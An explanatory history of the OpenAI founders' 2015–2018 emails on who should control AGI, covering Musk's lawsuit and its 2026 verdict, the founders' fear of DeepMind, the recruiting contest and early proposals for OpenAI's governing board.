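# The OpenAI founders' private emails on who should control AGI, 2015–2018

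## The founders, the lawsuit and how the emails became public

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Over the next three years four of its founders, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued by email about how to keep any one person or company from controlling artificial general intelligence, and which of them should run OpenAI. The argument became public because Musk later sued. Between March 2024 and May 2026, the two sides and the federal court in California that heard the case released much of the correspondence.

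Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The founders' wording varied. Altman wrote of "the first general AI" in 2015, and Sutskever wrote of "full human level AI" in 2016. Nobody had built AGI, and the founders thought DeepMind was the laboratory most likely to do so. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded the London company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In the emails, "Demis", "DeepMind" and "Google" mostly refer to the same competitor.

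### The people

Musk was running the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX in 2015. He gave OpenAI much of its early money and co-chaired it with Altman until February 2018. In 2023 he started a competitor, xAI.

Altman was president of Y Combinator ("YC" in the emails), a firm that funds and advises technology startups. He first pitched the laboratory to Musk as a YC project, and he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019. Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same post at OpenAI and is now its president. Sutskever, who had worked on machine translation at Google, led OpenAI's research and left in 2024. Brockman and Sutskever ran the laboratory day to day. In the arguments of 2017 they often wrote as a pair, and they had to satisfy both Musk and Altman.

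Shivon Zilis, who was often copied on the emails, carried messages between Musk and OpenAI in 2017. Some of the surviving evidence of Musk's demands is her account of them in text messages to Brockman. She later sat on OpenAI's board, and she has four children with Musk. Neither had said publicly that they had children together before Business Insider reported it in 2022. She was a co-plaintiff in Musk's lawsuit for a time and testified at the trial. Her 2017 messages therefore come from someone who was unusually well placed to know Musk's thinking and who had ties to both sides.

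### Nonprofits, companies and the form in between

Much of the quarrel is about what kind of legal entity OpenAI should be. A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and pay salaries, but nobody may take the surplus as profit, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its charter. It raises money mainly through gifts, which is a serious disadvantage if it needs billions.

An ordinary company, which the emails call a "C corp" after a chapter of the US tax code, sells shares. Its shareholders elect directors, who run the business for the shareholders' financial benefit. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman objected to buying a chip company through Tesla because, they wrote, Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not align with OpenAI's mission.

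A public benefit corporation, called a "B-corp" in the emails, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose alongside profit. It has shareholders like any other company, and its charter restricts what the directors may aim at but leaves open who appoints them, so one person can control it outright. This matters for the founders' later arguments.

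In March 2019, OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under its nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In 2025, it turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* recounts. The foundation received 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft 27 percent.

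### From the first email to the last warning

The events below begin with Altman's first approach to Musk and end with Musk's last warning. The first two come from emails that Musk's lawyers filed in court. Nearly all the rest come from a post by OpenAI (2024) that reproduces the messages.

- **25 May 2015:** Altman asks Musk whether YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI" that a nonprofit would hold for the world.
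- **24 June 2015:** Altman proposes a governing board of five, with Musk and himself among them.
- **20 November 2015:** Musk doubts the structure and suggests an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit.
- **December 2015:** The founders announce OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **12 July 2017:** Sutskever writes that AGI may need up to $10 billion of hardware.
- **13 July 2017:** Musk, by Brockman's account, says a nonprofit may no longer be the right form.
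- **11 August 2017:** OpenAI's program beats top players at one-against-one *Dota 2*, a video game; Musk calls it "the triggering event" for the next step.
- **13 September 2017:** Musk proposes a board on which he would "unequivocally have initial control".
- **15 September 2017:** Musk's wealth manager registers a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.
- **20 September 2017:** Sutskever and Brockman send the message with the subject line "Honest Thoughts", and Musk ends the talks within minutes.
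- **31 January 2018:** Musk writes that OpenAI is on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".
- **20 February 2018:** Musk says goodbye to the staff; he leaves the board that month.
- **26 December 2018:** Musk tells the others that OpenAI needs "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### What Musk claimed and what OpenAI answered

On 29 February 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in state court in San Francisco, accusing them of breaking a founding agreement to develop AI for humanity's benefit instead of for profit. He withdrew that suit in June. On 5 August he filed a new one in the federal court for northern California, where it went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

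The federal suit had grown to 26 claims by November 2024, with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added as a defendant, though it later shrank. Musk also asked the judge to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case ran, and she refused in March 2025. She held that Musk and Zilis had no standing to bring the claim that OpenAI's directors stood to gain from their own transaction, because neither had a current role at OpenAI. Fortune (2025) identified the heart of the feud as another claim in the request, that Musk gave his money on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. Musk submitted emails with Altman and Brockman as evidence.

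In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she called the evidence unclear but would not dismiss the accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust. On 24 April, the last working day before jury selection, she let Musk drop his fraud claims. Two of the 26 claims remained, according to Fortune (2026).

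The two claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a defined charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. Whoever holds the property must then use it for that purpose. Musk argued that he gave money for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely and openly, that Altman and Brockman moved its staff and technology into a for-profit company, and that they and Microsoft then grew rich from it. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's structure to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos.

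There was no signed founding contract to show the jury, so the first step depended heavily on old messages. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes the central ones. In 2015 Altman texted Musk to ask for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote of a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely.

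OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's gifts came without conditions, so there was no trust to breach. They said he had backed a for-profit in 2017 and left when the others refused him control of it. They also said that he sued to hurt a competitor and did so too late. In April 2025 OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of fraudulent business practices. The judge allowed that claim to proceed in August, as Sophia (2025) reported for Reuters.

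At trial, the two accounts came close on whether OpenAI could have a for-profit entity. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that Musk testified he had supported one, but objected to a for-profit that overshadowed the nonprofit and enriched its managers. In the summer of 2017, all the founders were prepared to have a business, but they fell out over its terms. This makes it hard to sustain the popular version of the dispute, in which Musk defended a pure charity against founders who wanted a business.

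Accounts differ on how much Musk gave. In court papers of November 2024, he put the total at $44 million between 2016 and 2020. OpenAI had said in its March 2024 post that it was less than $45 million. At the trial, Molo used $38 million in his closing argument, and the press adopted that figure. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, OpenAI's side told the court that Musk had promised $1 billion. All three figures are less than a twentieth of that amount.

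### Who released the documents

The correspondence came out in five main batches, and in the first four one side or the other did the choosing.

OpenAI was the first to publish any of the emails, releasing a handful in a post on 5 March 2024, five days after the state suit was filed. Its executives chose them to show that Musk had known OpenAI would need far more money than a nonprofit could raise and had wanted to take charge himself.

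Musk's lawyers responded in November 2024 by attaching a much larger set of emails to the expanded federal complaint. The set includes the founding exchanges of May and June 2015, which helped his case because in them Altman proposes a nonprofit whose technology would belong to the world. It also includes the Honest Thoughts email as an exhibit, although that message does little to help Musk.

On 13 December 2024 OpenAI replied with a post titled *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, the source of most of the timeline above. The title fairly indicates how OpenAI selected the emails. OpenAI placed them, with some passages redacted, in a narrative of its own and added text messages between Brockman and Zilis. The post also includes the Honest Thoughts email, with a slight difference from the court exhibit. In a sentence about considering a final commitment, the exhibit reads "given the non-solicit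 agreement" and the post reads "even the non-solicit agreement". The difference doesn't affect the argument, but it is a reason to compare both versions before relying on exact wording.

The fourth batch came from a private journal that Brockman kept in 2017. Musk's lawyers obtained it through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In January 2026 they put extracts into the public court file, and OpenAI published further passages to supply what it called the missing context. Molo later questioned Brockman in front of the jury about an entry containing the words "morally bankrupt".

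The last documents to become public were the trial exhibits of April and May 2026. Both sides offered exhibits and the judge decided which to admit, so they are the closest thing to a joint record. The material is mixed. According to AI Law Wiki, the exhibits released around 1 May included OpenAI founding emails from 2015, receipts for Tesla cars and correspondence with the video game designer Hideo Kojima.

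The lawsuit shaped which years are well documented. Musk needed proof of a promise made in 2015, and OpenAI needed proof that he had wanted a company of his own in the late summer of 2017. The published record for 2016 is thin because nobody was making promises or demands that a lawyer could use.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 before a nine-member advisory jury, whose finding the judge was free to adopt or reject. The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court had their verdict at 10:23. They found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, including the one that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence"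 for the jury's finding.

While the jury deliberated, the judge began a hearing on what Musk should receive if he won. The verdict interrupted a damages expert who had spent an hour tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, starting when he knew of the conduct he complained about. He filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024, so the jury had to decide whether he knew before 5 August 2021. It found that he did (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*).

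The answer depended on which event counted as the breach. OpenAI pointed to the early dates: Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017, and the capped-profit company dates from 2019. Musk pointed to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps on profit and completed the breach, or at least first made him aware of it. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that the judge had twice refused to settle this herself because it was a dispute of fact. In December 2024, OpenAI published an exchange from March 2019 in which it sent Musk an advance copy of its announcement of the capped-profit structure. According to OpenAI, his only comment was a request to make explicit that he had no financial interest in it. This weakens his claim that he discovered the problem years later, though he could have known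 that a for-profit arm existed without knowing that it would take over the charity.

Both camps overstated what had happened. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said nobody who had followed the case could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity". William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were just stories. Musk is right that the court never ruled on his accusation, but Savitt is also right that the jurors decided a question of fact, rejecting Musk's testimony about when he understood what was going on. The verdict form, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reproduced, has answers only on timing, so it doesn't show whether the jurors thought Altman and Brockman had looted a charity or done nothing wrong.

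The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust or whether anyone breached it. Nor did it reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he tried to hire away its staff for a rival project. It made no finding on the events of 2017, so readers of the documents must still judge whether Musk wanted lasting control, whether the others meant what they told him about the nonprofit, and whose account of the September talks is accurate. The trial did require the participants to explain those documents under oath, in answer to questions from opposing lawyers.

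### The appeal and the other cases

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He had only announced an appeal, though some headlines reported that one was already under way. The verdict still stood in late November 2026, and press coverage up to then had reported no ruling on an appeal.

Musk's remaining claims in California are antitrust claims about the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft. Gonzalez Rogers had set them aside for a possible second phase. She said one thing she took from the first trial was that "there is a lot of competition" in the industry. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) read this remark as a bad sign for Musk. In *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, however, Swift and Wilts (2026)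 reported that Musk won an order in July that could lead the court to consider those claims after all.

In a separate Texas case, which does not concern the founders' emails, two of Musk's companies accuse OpenAI and Apple of conspiring to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. Apple settled in September 2026. A jury in Fort Worth is due to hear the claims against OpenAI in March 2027, according to a Chinese account of a Reuters story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

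### The subject the judge kept out

The founders' stated reason for starting OpenAI was that AGI might be catastrophic in the wrong hands, or in anyone's. Gonzalez Rogers kept that subject out of her courtroom almost entirely. When Molo asked what his expert witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, could discuss, she replied that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The term covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Each side kept accusing the other of caring too little about safety, and according to Law360 she repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on the subject or arguing about it at length. Some jurors sent in questions about AI safety, but she did not let the lawyers respond.

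Her reason was that the case concerned a charitable trust. She said a federal court might one day try a case about AI harming humanity, but "that is not this trial". Out of the jury's hearing, she called the whole trial "a gigantic irony", because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit company in the same field.

The ruling is hard to fault on relevance, because whether AGI could kill everyone does not settle who broke a promise to a donor. But it makes the trial less helpful for understanding the emails. Three weeks of testimony tested the founders' accounts of money, titles and shares but barely addressed the fear they gave as their reason for wanting them.

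## The fear of DeepMind and the case for a rival laboratory

Altman put the case for a new laboratory to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015, in an email with the subject line "question". The text, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces from the court record, is only six sentences long, but it holds the whole argument for founding OpenAI. Written out as premises, the argument goes like this:

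1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If AI is coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.
3. YC could get many of the fifty or so best researchers to join a new project.
4. A nonprofit could hold the technology for the world, while the researchers earned what a successful startup might pay them.
5. Therefore YC should start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

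Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

Altman argued for very little of this. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop AI and that the answer was "almost definitely not", but he didn't give his reasons. He also didn't explain what was wrong with Google, presumably because Musk already agreed with him. His confidence about recruitment was a guess informed by his work funding startups. The only practical arrangements he outlined were for ownership and pay, and the outline left open nearly everything the founders later fought over.

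The argument also depends on three premises that Altman left out and that nobody defended in the published emails of 2015. The first is that whoever builds AGI first will gain a large and lasting advantage, since otherwise it hardly matters who does. The second is that the new laboratory has a real chance of winning, because if it comes second it may only have made Google hurry. The third is that the laboratory will still be better than Google when it wins.

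Altman went from arguing that AI couldn't be stopped to arguing that someone else should build it first, without considering whether it could be slowed down or its builders regulated. He did promise that the project would "aggressively support all regulation". But in June he told Musk that a letter on regulation, which the two had evidently discussed before, should wait until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. The delay may have been sensible, since a working laboratory would give the letter more weight, but it meant that the founders started their own laboratory before they asked for regulation.

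The Manhattan Project was an odd model for a technology meant to belong to the world, because the US government ran it in secret and kept the bomb. The project did start from a similar fear, that Germany would build a bomb first, and work continued after Germany surrendered.

### What Musk was afraid of

Musk gave the missing reason on February 19, 2016, two months after the launch, when he wrote to the other three that the probability of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it might stay under 50 percent for the next two to three years but would likely pass 10 percent. He didn't define a "deep mind", but Sutskever took the subject to be "full human level AI" in his reply. The month before, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at Go, a board game at which many researchers had expected people to keep beating computers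 for years.

Sutskever was much calmer. In the exchange, which OpenAI published in its December 2024 post, he told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. The unsolved problems he listed included learning without labelled examples and applying what a system learns in one task to another. He did not dispute Musk's figure or give his own.

DeepMind had not built human-level AI by early 2019, but that counts only a little against Musk's estimate, since things with a 10 percent chance usually don't happen. A better reason to distrust the estimate is the rule he gave in the same message, that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A manager may do well to follow that rule, but following it means deliberately estimating too high. The 10 percent is therefore better evidence of how Musk wanted OpenAI to behave than of how close DeepMind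 was.

Three days later Musk wrote the message that reporters have quoted most often. He said DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". If he was right about the philosophy, even a small chance of one permanent ruler over everybody would justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. So the case for urgency depends mostly on whether DeepMind had such a philosophy, and Musk offered the others no evidence that it did.

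### The evidence about DeepMind's aims

Nobody in the published emails quotes Hassabis on who should control AGI or cites a DeepMind document. The only message from DeepMind's side dates from January 2016. Lawyers redacted the sender's name in the court exhibit, but Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a repost of Hayden Field's May 2026 article for The Verge, identifies him as Hassabis. He objected to OpenAI's enthusiasm for giving AI away, which he said would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might make things more dangerous. His objection doesn't show that he wanted to be a dictator, because anyone worried about safety might also dislike openness. Sutskever himself accepted much of the objection that same morning.

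The rest is rumour. In 2018 Zilis passed Musk a story, at second or third hand, that some people around DeepMind avoided company email and met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought Hassabis might be spying on them. If Hassabis was spying on them, that would make him a bad boss, but it has no bearing on what he would do with AGI.

Musk's state of mind is better documented. Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times" and was "fixated" on him. The first thing Brockman remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI, which Altman also attended, was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" Brockman was a defendant with an interest in making Musk look obsessive, but Musk's emails support his account. Musk called one dinner with Hassabis "extremely alarming" and wrote afterwards that DeepMind was playing the Super Bowl while OpenAI played the Puppy Bowl, a television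 show in which puppies chase toys.

Musk knew more about DeepMind than he put in the emails. He was an early investor, and before OpenAI existed he hosted a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX. The best support for his phrase comes from a biography friendly to Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). According to passages quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" gave the best chance of safe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that word for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. Hassabis imagined gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on building superintelligence safely.

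Musk therefore had some basis for the idea, but he changed it significantly. As Mallaby describes it, Hassabis wanted one team to build AGI, which is different from wanting one mind to rule afterwards. A lone team that succeeded would still hold enormous power, so it matters whom the team answers to, and the plan for a secluded research centre left that open. Altman's "Manhattan Project", which would also have gathered most of the top researchers in one place, raised the same question. Altman at least proposed an owner, a nonprofit acting for the world, and in June he added a small governing board.

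Musk also feared Google, Hassabis's employer, for a different reason. He worried that machines would replace people and that the machines' owner wouldn't mind. At the trial, he traced OpenAI back to an argument in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who puts humans ahead of digital minds (Fortune, 2026). A rival laboratory helps against a monopoly but much less against this danger, since a second company can lose control of its machines as easily as the first.

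Google's ownership also makes it less plausible that Hassabis, whose victory Musk had dreaded for a decade, would personally end up in charge of the world. Hassabis did not have the final say in his own company. Mallaby describes considerable tension around 2017 between him and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped back in a reorganisation of Google's AI leadership, according to The AI Daily Brief's *Google's AI Leadership Shakeup* (2026).

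Musk also had a grudge against DeepMind. He tried to buy the company in early 2014 and lost to Google, whose attention he may have drawn to it himself by bragging to Page about his stake. Mallaby thinks that Musk stayed bitter and wanted nobody to build AI if he couldn't. Mallaby also reports that Musk called Hassabis an "evil genius" because Hassabis had once worked on a video game of that name. These readings of Musk's motives should be discounted somewhat, because the book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to its publisher, Penguin Random House, though Mallaby also drew on critics and rivals, including Sutskever. Even if Musk held a grudge, he could still have been right to fear Hassabis.

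The accusation was still circulating in October 2025, when Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Hassabis had planned to be an "AGI dictator". Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, so he has no first-hand knowledge of what DeepMind intended in 2015, and his wording is close to Sutskever and Brockman's 2017 email.

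### What Hassabis and DeepMind have said

Hassabis seems never to have responded directly to the "one mind" phrase, but he has said a good deal about the plan behind it and doesn't disown it. On Google DeepMind's podcast, he said he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the last few years before AGI. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, so the comparison at least partly answers the question of whom the single team would work for. Such a laboratory would be very different from a secret base or a division of Google.

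According to a history in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), DeepMind's founders thought the technology they were building was dangerous, but believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded the company with Hassabis and Shane Legg, saw no contradiction in this and said the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" of technologies that would bring huge benefits. Five years later, Altman and Musk reasoned the same way about themselves. Each group thought AGI was dangerous in most hands but made an exception for its own. An outsider in 2015 would have had little basis for choosing between them, except that Google already owned DeepMind.

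Hassabis was angry about the founding of OpenAI. In Mallaby's account, Musk and Reid Hoffman, an investor who became one of OpenAI's first donors, came to the SpaceX meeting as invited guests, heard DeepMind's plans, and used them to "double-cross" Hassabis. Mallaby writes that OpenAI's founding was the Fall for those who believed in a single project. Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

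In public he has put it more mildly. He told Axios (2025) that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it gets to keep it safe, and that rules only work if most countries agree to them. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a later proposal. These statements don't show what he would have done with a monopoly. He also had selfish reasons to dislike a race, because his laboratory was ahead when OpenAI began.

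### The contest for researchers

The founders' fear of DeepMind had its most direct effect on OpenAI's funding. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement, and Musk objected to the sum in it, writing that OpenAI needed "a much bigger number than $100M" or it would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't. He insisted that the commitment was real, but he chose the figure for how it would sound, not from a budget, and he gave less than a twentieth of it himself.

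On the morning of 11 December, the day the announcement was due, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to kill the project. He wrote that DeepMind's people were "literally cornering people at NIPS", the main annual conference on machine learning, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before the offers arrived. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and offered to call anyone who was wavering. Sutskever gave his word within the hour.

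Sutskever was then at Google and had gone back and forth several times about leaving. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes Musk's pre-trial testimony of September 2025, in which he called Sutskever the most crucial recruit. Musk said that Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis had all done everything they could to keep him. Page stopped speaking to Musk afterwards and still hadn't resumed ten years later.

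The day after the launch, the founding team's salaries went up from $175,000 to $275,000. In return, Brockman and Altman asked the team for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers. By February 2016, Brockman was hiring again and unsure how much to offer, so he sent Musk a list of what he knew about the market.

| Who | Employer or bidder | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Founding team | OpenAI | $275,000, plus YC stock |
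| New hires | OpenAI | $175,000, plus a bonus of about $125,000 in cash or stock |
| John Schulman | DeepMind (offer) | $250,000; he thought he could get $300,000 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | Facebook (spoken offer) | about $1.25 million |
| Andrew Tulloch | Facebook (current pay) | $800,000, much of it stock |
| Ian Goodfellow | Google (current pay) | $165,000, plus $600,000 in stock |
| Unnamed researchers | Apple (offers) | $550,000, presumably plus stock |

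Musk's line about "extreme mental stress" comes from his reply to this list, in which he told Brockman to go higher on pay because without the world's best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". The figures don't really support that. DeepMind's is the lowest outside offer on the list and is below what OpenAI was by then paying its own founding team. Facebook was the expensive competitor, and Musk didn't mention it. DeepMind's single offer is weak evidence, and Schulman may have received it before the bidding in December. Still, Musk's fear of DeepMind plainly didn't come from the pay data.

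Altman guessed that he could recruit many of the top fifty, and OpenAI opened with nine founding technical staff. Brockman thought that by February only two of the very best scientists were missing. One was Alex Graves, whom he called a "DeepMind loyalist". The other was Goodfellow, who took the job and went back to Google a year later. This early success, when the laboratory was only two months old, makes recruitment the best-supported premise in the May email.

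Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because there was less urgency. The nonprofit structure was supposed to make OpenAI safer than Google, but within a couple of years of the launch Musk had come to see it as a handicap in competing with Google.

On 16 February 2018 Zilis wrote to Musk that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and that it seemed irresponsible not to find a way. Altman had proposed getting ahead of Google, but Zilis was asking Musk to hold Hassabis back. She didn't write what that would involve. Musk suggested that they talk by phone and doubted that he could do it "in a meaningful way".

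### Neutral in public

When Brockman sent Musk the draft announcement in November 2015, he wrote that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group", collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards humanity winning "rather than any particular group or company". He also thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk approved the draft subject to "adjustments for neutrality", meaning it should sound less like a YC project. In the same reply he asked for the larger funding figure, to set against Google's.

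The text that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December kept to Brockman's line. He and Sutskever, who signed it, named no competitor. They promised to "freely collaborate with others across many institutions" and expected to work with companies. They mentioned the $1 billion but acknowledged that OpenAI would spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. They came closest to criticizing anyone when they wrote that it would be important to have a leading institution able to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", which implied that some institutions might not.

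Earlier drafts were slightly more pointed and implied that somebody was concentrating power. On 8 December Musk proposed a sentence about making sure that the power of AI was "not overly concentrated", and in Altman's version it was not to be "concentrated in the hands of the few". The published sentence says only that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible".

A few hours after Altman's warning about the counteroffers, Musk wrote to the new staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well" but had right on their side. Altman had already told him that the staff were saying much the same, that DeepMind unfortunately lacked "do the right thing" as an argument. OpenAI's public announcement that day promised free collaboration.

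The announcement left out the founders' belief that one particular company must not win, though it would be too strong to call it a lie. OpenAI did publish research and work with outsiders, and new organisations don't usually open by insulting the market leader. The announcement was also a recruiting advertisement. Musk told Altman that its whole point was to attract top talent, and much of that talent worked at Google and had friends at DeepMind. Musk now speaks freely about opposing Google. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told The Economist in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI.

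### Whether a rival made the danger worse

The obvious objection is that a second laboratory creates a race, and that people in a race cut corners. Musk now partly accepts this. In the same interview he said that founding OpenAI had sped up AI development, and he pointed to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff started, as an effect he hadn't foreseen. The best reply is that a race was coming anyway. Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind in 2014 and was paying researchers more than either laboratory by 2016, so Google would not have been alone for long. If it had been alone, it would have been careful only for as long as its owners chose to be, because nobody could have made them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that DeepMind would have had the field to itself. It is weaker on speed, because a race that starts five years later leaves five more years for safety research and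 regulation. It is weaker still on the release of ChatGPT. Until late 2022, according to the *Book review*, the AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models, and OpenAI then rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. If so, the laboratory that Musk and Altman had founded to beat Google was racing against its own former employees. The reply also depends on Altman's opening premise that nobody can stop AI, when it needs the stronger premise that nobody can even slow it down.

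## Spreading the power of AI: individual wills, a small board and openness

The founders wanted to keep any one company from controlling AGI by spreading its power, but they meant three different things by this. A laboratory can give the technology to many people, so that each has an AI to use. It can share the benefits, such as medicines or money, while keeping the technology to itself. Or it can share the decisions, so that many people have a say in what AGI is for. It can do any one of these without doing the others.

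The messages and drafts from June 2015 to March 2016 contain a lot about the technology and the benefits, but very little about sharing decisions.

| Message or draft | Technology | Benefits | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 24 June 2015 | AI for "individual empowerment" | "for the good of the world" | Five people settle unclear cases |
| Altman, 20 November 2015 | Board can block release | Not mentioned | Three directors, who elect two more |
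| Musk's launch draft, 8 December 2015 | Spread "as broadly as possible" | To benefit humanity "as a whole" | A future "desired by the sum of humanity", with no method |
| Altman's launch draft, 8 December 2015 | Spread "as broadly as possible" | "maximal positive human impact" | Not mentioned |
| Sutskever, 2 January 2016 | Less open as AI gets closer | For everyone | Not mentioned |
| Brockman, 21 March 2016 | Many agents of similar ability | OpenAI gives all of them away | OpenAI chooses what to share |

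### Five people and the good of the world

Altman set out the first plan in his email of 24 June 2015. OpenAI, still unnamed, would create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment, which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious how to do that, a board of five would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates of Microsoft, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman wanted the researchers' financial rewards not to depend on what they built, which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. He also thought whoever ran the team probably shouldn't sit on the board. Musk replied "Agree on all".

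The five board members would have ended up deciding most of what mattered, although Altman wrote as if they would handle only the cases that weren't obvious. With AGI, hardly any important case would be obvious. No one could work out from "the good of the world" alone whether a foreign government should get the technology, or whether to release a system that can design viruses as well as vaccines.

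A five-member board spreads power more than putting one person in charge, which is what Musk feared at DeepMind, because no member can act without persuading two others. But five people are still a tiny group compared with everyone else on Earth, and all five had made their careers in the American technology industry. Altman chose the names and described no way for outsiders to remove anyone. In this respect, the board resembled Google more than the founders would have liked. Google's founders controlled about half of its shareholders' votes, so outside investors had limited power over them. A nonprofit has no shareholders at all, which frees its directors from pressure to make money but also leaves nobody who can vote them out.

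Altman might have replied that the board's power would be temporary, because its five members would have little left to decide once everybody had AI. This would be true only if they gave the technology away permanently. To be able to withhold a dangerous system, the board would have to keep control of it, and so keep the power that Altman wanted to distribute.

In fairness, the proposed board was a sketch for a group of seven to ten researchers in a spare building in Mountain View, and small boards are normal for nonprofits. Altman proposed only to "start with" five members. The launch announcement doesn't list Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz as donors, advisers or co-chairs.

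Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly who studies the ethics of automation, noted that OpenAI promised a good outcome for all and asked "who gets to define what the good outcome is?" He added that some of the backers had libertarian views that the public might not share. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) reproduced his comments four days after the launch. Altman had answered Lin's question privately in June, in an email Lin had not seen, by proposing five people, including himself and Musk.

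### The board's consent

By 20 November 2015 the plan had changed. Altman told Musk that the directors would be the two of them and Sutskever, and that the three would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The outsiders would bring other views, but any two of the original directors could choose both of them and then form a majority with either one. Two years later the founders fell out over who would fill the seats on a new board.

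Altman also proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' employment contracts refer to this rule. Musk objected to the link with YC and to the pay arrangements, but didn't comment on the rule.
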